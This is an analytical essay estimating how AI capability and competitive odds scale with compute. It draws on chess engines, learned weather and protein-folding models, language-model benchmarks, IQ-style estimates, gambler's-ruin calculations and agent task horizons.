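The share of progress due to hardware also depends on the period and the method used to measure it. Of the 1,215 Elo points between Rebel on its 1994 computer and Stockfish 13 on a modern one, better hardware alone accounts for 23%. Over the eight years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, the hardware share is about half. The 88% in the five-field study is much higher, but it measures how closely ratings and compute rose together. There may be no single correct share, since newer software seems to gain more from the same increase in compute. Stockfish 8 gained about 52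 points per doubling, compared with 36 for Rebel.

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), which examined how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke had Stockfish 8, from 2016, play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, limiting how many positions it could search. He then used old benchmarks to match those limits to real machines. Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a home computer chip from 1994. By comparison, Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips and could examine 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

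This result comes from a simulation that assumed a modern amount of memory, not what a 1994 computer had. Hippke admits that this may be unrealistic for very old machines. He thinks his compute estimates could be wrong by 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which would move the date by about a year at most. The larger conclusion that better software can substitute for a supercomputer's extra computing power still seems safe.

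Later comparisons support the same conclusion. Stockfish 13 matches Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the compute, and Rebel with about an 800th.

Hippke explains that Stockfish's developers test each change to the code with thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of cheap compute. Programmers in 1994 may therefore not have been able to write it, and some of the apparent progress in software is an indirect result of progress in hardware.

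Still, the chess record makes cost less of a worry. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computers behind top chess programs peaked with Deep Blue and has since fallen, while ratings kept rising. In Go, costs rose for a while, reaching a new peak in 2016 when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

### Learned models in weather forecasting

Software has since changed more in weather forecasting than in chess. A learned weather model predicts conditions a few hours ahead using a neural network trained on decades of past weather, instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Forecasters feed each prediction back into the model to forecast further ahead.

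The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned weather model alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the learned model beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. NOAA followed in December 2025. According to Carrier Management (2026), a 16-day forecast from NOAA's main learned model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based one. It also reported that NOAA found much smaller errors in the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones at longer range.

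According to the old trend line, cutting compute to 0.3% should have added about 0.8 °F to the temperature error. The comparison is loose, because the old record counts the capacity of NOAA's whole system. The trend line showed how one method improved with more compute, and it did not indicate that another method would need hundreds of times less compute.

TechSpot notes that such figures leave out the computing needed for training, but that can be small too. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly simple network in about six hours on 32 graphics chips. It had lower average errors than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model and matched GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that took about four weeks to train on 32 comparable chips.

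Learned models have steeper curves at first. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues trained five designs under the same conditions and found that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data processed. In the best design, processing ten times the data divided the squared error by up to 3.2, and so the typical error by about 1.8. That is far more than the 8% per tenfold increase in NOAA's record, although these were six-hour forecasts, and gains are easiest early in training.

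The steep part of the curve soon ends. Subramanian and colleagues trained two larger models, with 5 and 37.5 times the largest compute budget they had used to fit their curve, and both were less accurate than predicted. The most likely reason is a shortage of data on past weather, which more chips can't supply. The standard record has about 350,000 hourly snapshots since 1979, and the largest model went through its training data about 14 times.

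Learned weather models have not replaced physics-based ones everywhere. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, describes a May 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics model consistently beat three leading learned models at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Such extremes are by definition rare in the training data, and forecasts of them are often the ones that matter most.

Learned weather models also depend on supercomputers for their starting point and for much of their training data, which draws on decades of physics-based forecasts. When ECMWF introduced a set of 51 learned forecasts in July 2025, it still used a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that skips this step and works directly from observations.

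### Learned models in protein folding

The protein folding record covers five programs, and the method changed partway through it. Two of the programs, AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, learned from known protein structures. The researchers also had to estimate AlphaFold 1's compute, which they put at four times that of a similar program. A line fitted to these five points can't show how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from the new method.

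The appendix has a cleaner test. The team behind Rosetta@home, which predicts protein shapes on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers, kept its software fixed and calculated more candidate shapes for each protein. On the hardest proteins, the regression table gives a gain of only 0.3 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 6.7 across the five programs. (The accompanying text puts it at 3%, which would be about ten times as much, but still less than half of 6.7.)

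Rosetta started from a score of about 32 on these proteins. At a gain of 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would need nearly 200 such increases to reach 90, and even at 3 points it would need 19. The five programs' compute spans about five tenfold increases, so most of the rise in scores probably came from better methods.

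## Evidence from language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Most of these tasks have no opponent, so it isn't obvious what an Elo rating would mean. Psychologists had a similar problem comparing people who had taken different tests, and their solution has the same form as the Elo formula.

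### A task as the opponent

Item response theory gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, both on one scale. The usual formula is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where e is about 2.718. The slope s measures how sharply the question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. With 10 in place of e and 1/400 in place of s, this is the Elo formula, and the question is an opponent with a rating of its own. Chess puzzles already have such ratings.

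Success rates on tasks can also be converted into odds of beating a rival. Suppose model A solves a task 75% of the time and model B solves it 50% of the time, independently of each other. A alone succeeds in 37.5% of rounds, and B alone succeeds in 12.5%. If they repeat the task until only one of them succeeds in a round, and that model wins, A's odds of winning are 3 to 1. This equals A's odds of solving the task (3 to 1) divided by B's (1 to 1). Task difficulty cancels out in the division, so a given gap in ability produces the same odds of winning on hard and easy tasks with the same slope. However, the contest may take many rounds if both models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

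### Gains per tenfold compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It uses 1,324 scores to estimate one ability for each of 179 models, and one difficulty and one slope for each of 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but rescales the numbers.

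The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because stretching the scale and reducing every slope in proportion leaves all predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, has an ability of 2.65.

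Comparing models of different sizes that share a training method is a way to isolate the effect of compute. Only three families of such models had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Ability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. This equals 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute, with individual families ranging from 0.28 to 0.46. The average gain from a tenfold increase is a bit more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

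In the terms used for games, the compute exponent on a benchmark is 0.168 times the benchmark's slope. The exponent is only 0.17 on WinoGrande, and a benchmark would need a slope of about 6 for an exponent of 1. Because the exponent depends on the benchmark, a language model has no single exponent. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of them, and shallow when their difficulty varies widely.

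We can still roughly estimate typical values. The best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, which at the fitted slope is equivalent to a 26-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues note that recent benchmarks tend to saturate within one to two years. If that means going from 10% to 90% correct, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 81, and the exponent is about 1.3 for a one-year benchmark and 0.7 for a two-year one. These exponents are close to the range in board games, but they may reflect how people choose the difficulty of benchmarks more than how AI responds to compute, because benchmark writers want to avoid tests that models already pass or that all models will fail for ten years.

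Ability can also be expressed as a time horizon, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with ability. By their formula, ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 4.2, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.62.

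Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike the Celsius scale, don't have equal intervals. This is a good objection to concluding from a capability index that AI is improving exponentially or has stalled. It matters less for odds, which only require the formula to predict scores correctly. The formula does this fairly well, with some clear misses. For example, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability implied, and lower on one that uses images.

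### Whether value grows faster than ability

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". But he claimed that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

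Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies value by ten, the exponential and the logarithm cancel out, and value grows in proportion to resources. If each unit multiplies value by less than ten, returns on resources diminish, and if by more than ten, they increase. In all three cases, value grows exponentially with intelligence. In super-exponential growth, the multiplier rises with each unit. It might be 2 for the first unit, 4 for the second, 8 for the third and 16 for the fourth, so returns would look poor for the first three units and very good from then on.

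Altman gave no evidence for this. He did support a separate claim, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He noted that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. On the value of intelligence, he offered a thought experiment about having a million junior software engineers. The unsupported claim was also convenient for him, because his company needed the investment.

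Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that a moderate rise in the capability index had greatly increased the amount of AI research that models could do, and that this work had already roughly doubled the pace of progress. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers one kind of work over a short period and can't distinguish exponential from super-exponential growth in value.

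### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, draws a much less favorable conclusion from the same logarithmic relationship. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, its charts showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a perceptible improvement on the model before, and each took about 70 times as much compute. In most fields, people would take such figures as a sign that an approach wasn't working.

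His most striking number comes from OpenAI's 2020 experiments, in which halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

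The 20th power depends on that definition. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss down to zero. A formula from later experiments is

loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is the floor. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much compute, which is still a lot but nothing like a million. Ord counts the levelling-off against scaling, and for total loss he is right. It is a strange standard for judging a model, though, because much of what remains is an error that no intelligence could remove.

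The companies had a great deal of room to spend more, and Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures of quality, so he does not conclude that the companies were foolish. He disagrees with Altman less than it first appears, since both accept the logarithmic relationship and neither measures the value of each step.

A second essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), applies the argument to inference compute, the compute used to run a model. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in a setting that cost about $3,000 per puzzle, whereas an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord assumed that costs fall fourfold a year, so the gap would take about five years to close. That rate now looks too slow, and at Altman's tenfold a year the gap would close in three years. It would take only slightly longer if chips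 get 1.4 times cheaper each year, as Ord assumed, and software improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate.

Ord also points out that running a model thousands of times and keeping the best answer produces similar straight lines, so the line alone isn't evidence of a clever method. He would be more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper slope. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets chess programs ignore moves that cannot affect their choice, doubles the slope, and this would double the compute exponent too. Cutting the compute needed for every result to a third leaves the slope unchanged, and computer scientists would not usually call this great progress on a problem whose compute requirements grow exponentially.

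However, a constant factor is valuable in a contest between companies. If one company's software lead over its rival tripled every year, that company's odds of winning would grow exponentially.

### Rich and poor developers

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, draw the optimistic conclusion that diminishing returns will let developers with little money nearly catch up with the leaders. In their model, a "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training. The leader starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year).

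Effective compute combines these factors by counting better software as if it were extra compute. The meek developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. The table below applies the loss formula, with a floor of 1.7, to both growth rates. The last column is a separate calculation that uses an exponent of 0.6 from the chess record.

| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in loss | Distance to the floor, meek ÷ leader | Leader's odds if a = 0.6 |
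|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 98 to 1 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7.2 | 2,100 to 1 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, because the leader has hardly any avoidable loss left. But the leader's relative advantage keeps growing, and so do its odds of winning any contest where those odds follow a power law in compute. By the tenth year, the leader is spending about $340 million, compared with the meek developer's $1,000.

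The column that matters depends on what the models are used for. If a customer wants a decent summary of a document, the small gap in loss is probably the right measure. Gundlach and colleagues concede that competition may be different, which matters a good deal for anyone interested in power. In games, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead over its rival, at least until play is close to perfect.

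A small gap in loss can also mean large odds because loss is a logarithm. A gap of 0.09 means that the better model typically gives each actual token about 1.09 times as much probability as the other model. Over 100 tokens, those factors multiply to several thousand. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to identify the better predictor with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, a gap of 0.09 requires about 30 tokens. These are odds of predicting text, not of winning a conflict, but they show that models with nearly the same loss can still differ considerably. Some skills, such as arithmetic, also affect so few tokens that a model could lack them and still have almost the same average loss.

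There is little data on language models. The gap between cheap models and the best ones on a benchmark of exam questions was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed. But gaps on a fixed test have to narrow eventually, since the best models can't score above 100%. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

Their assumption that better algorithms help everyone equally is also doubtful. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. In his invented example, one method saves 10% at the scale where the meek developer starts and makes training four times as efficient at 100,000 times that scale. If this is common, poor developers will catch up more slowly than the model predicts, even when measured by loss.

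### IQ points per tenfold compute

An informal estimate that circulated online in 2026 equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with a gain of about 50 IQ points. It compares two S-shaped curves. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over a range of roughly 50 IQ points, and AI models' scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. If the two curves measure the same thing, 50 points correspond to a factor of ten in compute. This is a rough guess, and its proponent allows anything from 25 to 100 points.

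On this scale, raising a model's IQ from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which may be physically impossible. This limit only weakly supports the sceptics, because an AI with a much lower IQ could still beat a person in nearly every contest on the tasks that IQ tests measure. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so a lead of 100 IQ points would mean odds of about 6,600 to 1 on those tasks.

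Critics replied that benchmark designers choose the difficulty of their tasks, so the width of the curve would look much the same however fast AI improved. The defence was that the curves are symmetrical and similarly wide when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which makes that scale the natural one. This only partly answers the criticism, since designers could produce similar widths by aiming for tests that stay useful about as long as previous ones. Another critic compared large models with the smaller ones that companies train to imitate them. The estimate implied gaps of 30 to 100 IQ points between them, but the small models did not seem that much worse.

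Direct tests also suggest a lower figure. The TrackingAI project keeps an IQ test offline so that models can't have seen the answers. The best scores on it rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute was probably growing at least tenfold a year. The estimate's proponent thinks this figure is too low because AI abilities are so uneven.

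Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a gain of a little over one standard deviation (15 IQ points) per tenfold increase in effective compute, "with huge error bars". Part of the evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams such as the LSAT and the GRE. The two guesses differ by a factor of about three, and neither has much support beyond the human range, where there are no people to calibrate the scale.

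### How fast the cost of a given ability is falling

All of these estimates use effective compute, which grows partly because software improves. Ho and colleagues estimated software's contribution by subtracting the effect of compute from the progress of the best models, which left a gain of 0.297 units of ability a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

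The plausible range is 1 to 50, mostly because the slope is uncertain. The estimate is fourfold using the Llama 2 family and about twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 family. If extra compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the progress.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic also point to fast progress in software. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes training after the initial stage. A commenter there replied that the largest models may be exceptions.

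GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to the figure Ord uses. So most of the 2026 Claude models had at most five times the training compute of GPT-4, a model from early 2023. At the slope for Llama, five times the compute adds 0.27 units of ability, or about half a year of progress at the frontier. The comparison is loose because it spans different companies and training methods, but it suggests that much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from software.

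OpenAI's records of loss tell a more complicated story. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should track pretraining loss, which is the loss after the first stage of training, and published OpenAI's own figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. (OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so these values aren't comparable with the 1.7 above.)

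In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped yielding gains.

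The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the research accumulated over that time in one model around March 2026. If so, the average since GPT-4, roughly 0.04 a year, is a better guide than either of METR's lines. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ord suspects the shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little text to test on. The graph also plots loss against dates, not compute, so it cannot show whether the slope of the scaling curve has changed.

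Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The next table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), where the index is Anthropic's measure of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
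|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart but have almost the same loss, so a forecaster who looked only at loss would have seen almost no progress between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap to reinforcement learning.

Capability indices do include these gains. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, argues that this acceleration came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off boost from reasoning models at different times. If so, a company can gain a temporary lead by discovering a method first, even if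 its rivals have as many chips.

### What a lead in time is worth

We can use these growth rates to convert a lead in months into odds. Ord estimates that effective compute grows 12-fold a year and Redwood Research estimates about 15-fold, while the estimates of Ho and colleagues imply about 25-fold. If we cautiously assume tenfold growth, a company six months ahead has √10, or about 3.2, times its rival's effective compute.

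| Lead | Ratio of effective compute | Expected score, a = 0.6 | Expected score, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 24 months | 100 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

The lower of the two assumed exponents comes from the historical record of chess and the higher one from Hex. A contest between AI companies could have an exponent outside that range. In the model of competition between AI companies discussed earlier, a one-year lead gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, which corresponds to an exponent of only 0.38 at this growth rate.

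Actual leads have been short. In late 2025, the ten best models differed by at most about 0.2 units of ability, or a little over four months of progress. A model with a lead of that size would score about 62% at the lower exponent and 74% at the higher one.

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If effective compute grew 25-fold a year, a six-month lead would give scores of 72% and 88%. If AI systems sped up research until effective compute grew 100-fold a year, a six-month lead would give the same scores as a one-year lead does in the table.

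## Calculations for repeated contests and long tasks

On those assumptions, a company with a six-month lead would take between 67% and 81% of the points in a single contest. Over a long run of contests, its chance of coming out ahead could be much higher. Gwern uses this point against people who argue from computational complexity theory that AI will never be very powerful.

Gwern disputes every step of the argument that the difficulty of problems limits AI's advantage over people. According to this argument, most important problems get steeply harder as they get bigger, so even the best AI will solve problems only slightly larger than people can. Its rewards will therefore be only slightly greater, which will matter little in the long run. Gwern answers the last step by pointing to compound growth. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after fifty years.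 Small advantages can also multiply each other. If scientific output is the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity, someone who is 10% better on each produces 33% more.

Gwern's main example comes from chess. Komodo, probably the top engine in 2016, was rated 3358, and Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2882. Komodo's 476-point lead gives it an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo would lose about one game in 17, but only about one five-game match in 500.

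### Series of games

Komodo wins the match if it wins at least three of the five games. At 94% per game, it wins all five 73.4% of the time, exactly four 23.4% of the time and exactly three 3.0% of the time, so it wins the match 99.8% of the time.

Treating an expected score as a chance of winning ignores draws, but that has little effect on the result here. If the 0.94 came from 88% wins and 12% draws, Komodo would fail to win the match only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

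Smaller edges need longer series.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 25 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Over n games, the better player's expected margin grows in proportion to n, while the typical effect of luck grows only as √n, so the margin relative to luck also grows as √n. For nearly equal players, a best-of-n series multiplies the better player's edge over 50% by about 0.8 × √n. In a 25-game series that is a factor of about four, which turns a 51% chance of winning one game into a 54% chance of winning the series.

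The series multiplies a small rating lead, and therefore the compute exponent, by the same factor. For best of five the exact factor is 1.9, so an exponent of 0.6, as in the historical chess record, becomes 1.1, and returns go from diminishing to increasing. The effect is stronger for a heavy favourite, who has to lose three games to lose the match. Halving the chance of losing a game cuts the chance of losing the match about eightfold, and the exponent approaches three times its value for one game.

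The square root also means that a player with a small edge needs a long series to be likely to win it. A player who wins 55% of games needs about 270 games for a 95% chance of winning the series. A player who wins 51% needs about 6,800.

The compute exponents for chess and Hex come from the results of whole games, so they already include any advantage that builds up over the moves. Gwern notes that a slight advantage in choosing each chess move translates into almost certain victory. Applying the series calculation to the moves within a game would count that accumulation twice, so the calculation is only for contests of several games.

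### Contests to exhaustion

A series has a fixed length, but many contests continue until one side runs out of resources. Mathematicians have studied a simple model of such contests, called gambler's ruin, since the 1650s. Two players start with N units each. The loser of each round gives one unit to the winner, and the game ends when one player has none.

To find the odds, take any sequence of rounds that ends in victory for player A and swap every win with a loss. The new sequence ends in victory for player B. A's sequence contains exactly N more wins than losses, so it is more likely than B's by a factor of A's odds in one round, raised to the power N. This is true of every such pair of sequences, so

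odds of final victory = (odds per round)^N

A player who wins 55% of rounds has odds of 1.22 to 1 in each. With 10 units on each side, the odds of final victory are 7.4 to 1, and with 20 units they are 55 to 1. If the odds in each round equal the ratio of the two sides' compute raised to the power a, the odds of final victory equal that ratio raised to the power aN, where N is the number of units on each side. Even with two units each, an exponent of 0.6 becomes 1.2. With ten units each it becomes 6, so a side with twice its rival's compute has odds of 64 to 1.

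This agrees with the square-root result, although it looks much more powerful. A contest between nearly equal players with N units each lasts about N² rounds, so N is roughly the square root of the number of rounds played.

Unequal stakes matter a great deal. Suppose one rival is so rich that it can never run out. The poorer player's chance of surviving indefinitely is then

1 − (1 / odds per round)^(units at the start)

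A player who wins 55% of rounds and starts with one unit survives 18% of the time. Starting with five units raises this to 63%, and starting with ten raises it to 87%. With one unit, bad luck in the first few rounds usually ruins the player before the edge can build up a reserve.

The poorer player must win two thirds of the rounds to have an even chance of survival if it starts with one unit. That takes 3.2 times the rival's compute if the exponent is 0.6. With ten units, it needs to win only about 52% of the rounds, which takes 12% more compute than the rival has. A small newcomer with better AI is therefore in a weak position against a rich incumbent until it has built up some reserves, after which a slight edge is enough to give it an even chance.

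The weaker player would do better to keep the contest short. Suppose each player starts with ten units and the weaker one has a 45% chance of winning each round. If they stake one unit per round until one player runs out, the weaker player wins only 12% of the time. If it can stake all ten units on a single round, it wins 45% of the time. The result of the exhaustion calculation therefore depends on who chooses the stakes.

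### Tasks in which every step must succeed

A long task resembles a series in which one loss is fatal. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. For small error rates, this falls to one half at

length completed half the time ≈ 0.69 / e

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. An error rate of 1% gives about 69 steps, and 0.1% gives about 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

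If the odds of getting a step right grow as compute to the power a, as the odds of winning a game do, then task length also grows as compute to the power a, rather than logarithmically. This is because the error rate is roughly 1 divided by those odds when errors are rare. Each 400-point gain in rating therefore multiplies the length by ten, whereas it adds less and less to a score that cannot exceed 1.

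Returns to compute can still diminish. If the exponent a is 0.6, a task ten times as long takes about 46 times the compute, and one a thousand times as long takes 100,000 times the compute. If a is 1.25, a task ten times as long takes only 6.3 times the compute. Chaining steps gives increasing returns only if a is above 1, the same condition as for odds in a single contest.

A very low exponent also stays very low for long tasks. If errors in the steps of a task fell as slowly with added compute as the loss in Ord's example from OpenAI's 2020 experiments, an AI would need a million times the compute to complete a task twice as long.

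### An experiment with running totals

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the length formula to argue that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is. If step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92% and 96%, the gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, but the length of task a model completes half the time doubles with each gain.

They also tested how well language models perform on long tasks. A model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it measured only how reliably a model can carry out a known procedure.

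In the first experiment, the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If the error rate were constant, that would mean about 5% errors per turn, far more than at the start. Larger models clearly lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from any model family and chose not to fit a scaling law, so the experiment doesn't show whether the length of error-free runs grew faster or slower than compute.

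To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers. When the record contained more mistakes, the model made more mistakes at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was correct, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

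A final test measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their error rates were constant, the models would make one mistake in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 additions respectively. All three would then score above 99.8% on single additions, so a short test would hardly separate them, even though GPT-5 can do tasks 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro can.

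This is good evidence that small differences in accuracy can become large differences in the length of task a model can complete. It is weaker evidence about whether more compute is worth the money, because adding numbers has one correct procedure, while real projects allow many approaches and many kinds of error. Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

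### The failure rate of AI agents

METR's time horizons are the best data on more realistic tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to each AI agent's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, which an agent usually finishes several times faster.

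Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need. Then

chance of success = 2^(−length / 50% horizon)

and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes Monday's work half the time would complete both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time.

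Given a 50% horizon, the model predicts the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon about a 70th as long. Ord compared the 80% prediction with results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons across models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon.

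| | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| METR's models in general | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 |
| Falling failure rate (Ord's later model) | 0.15 |

The measured ratios are consistently below the prediction. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a reanalysis of METR's data. In the revised model, the chance of success is 2^(−(length / horizon)^0.6), so the failure rate falls as the task goes on. For a task four times as long as the agent's horizon, this model predicts success about 20% of the time, while the constant-rate model predicts 6%.

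People's success falls even more slowly with length, with a power of about 0.37 in place of 0.6. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and still more than 20% of those lasting twelve hours. (Ord's first essay gives 6% as the constant-rate prediction for twelve hours, but that comes from halving the chance at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. The correct figure is about 0.4%.)

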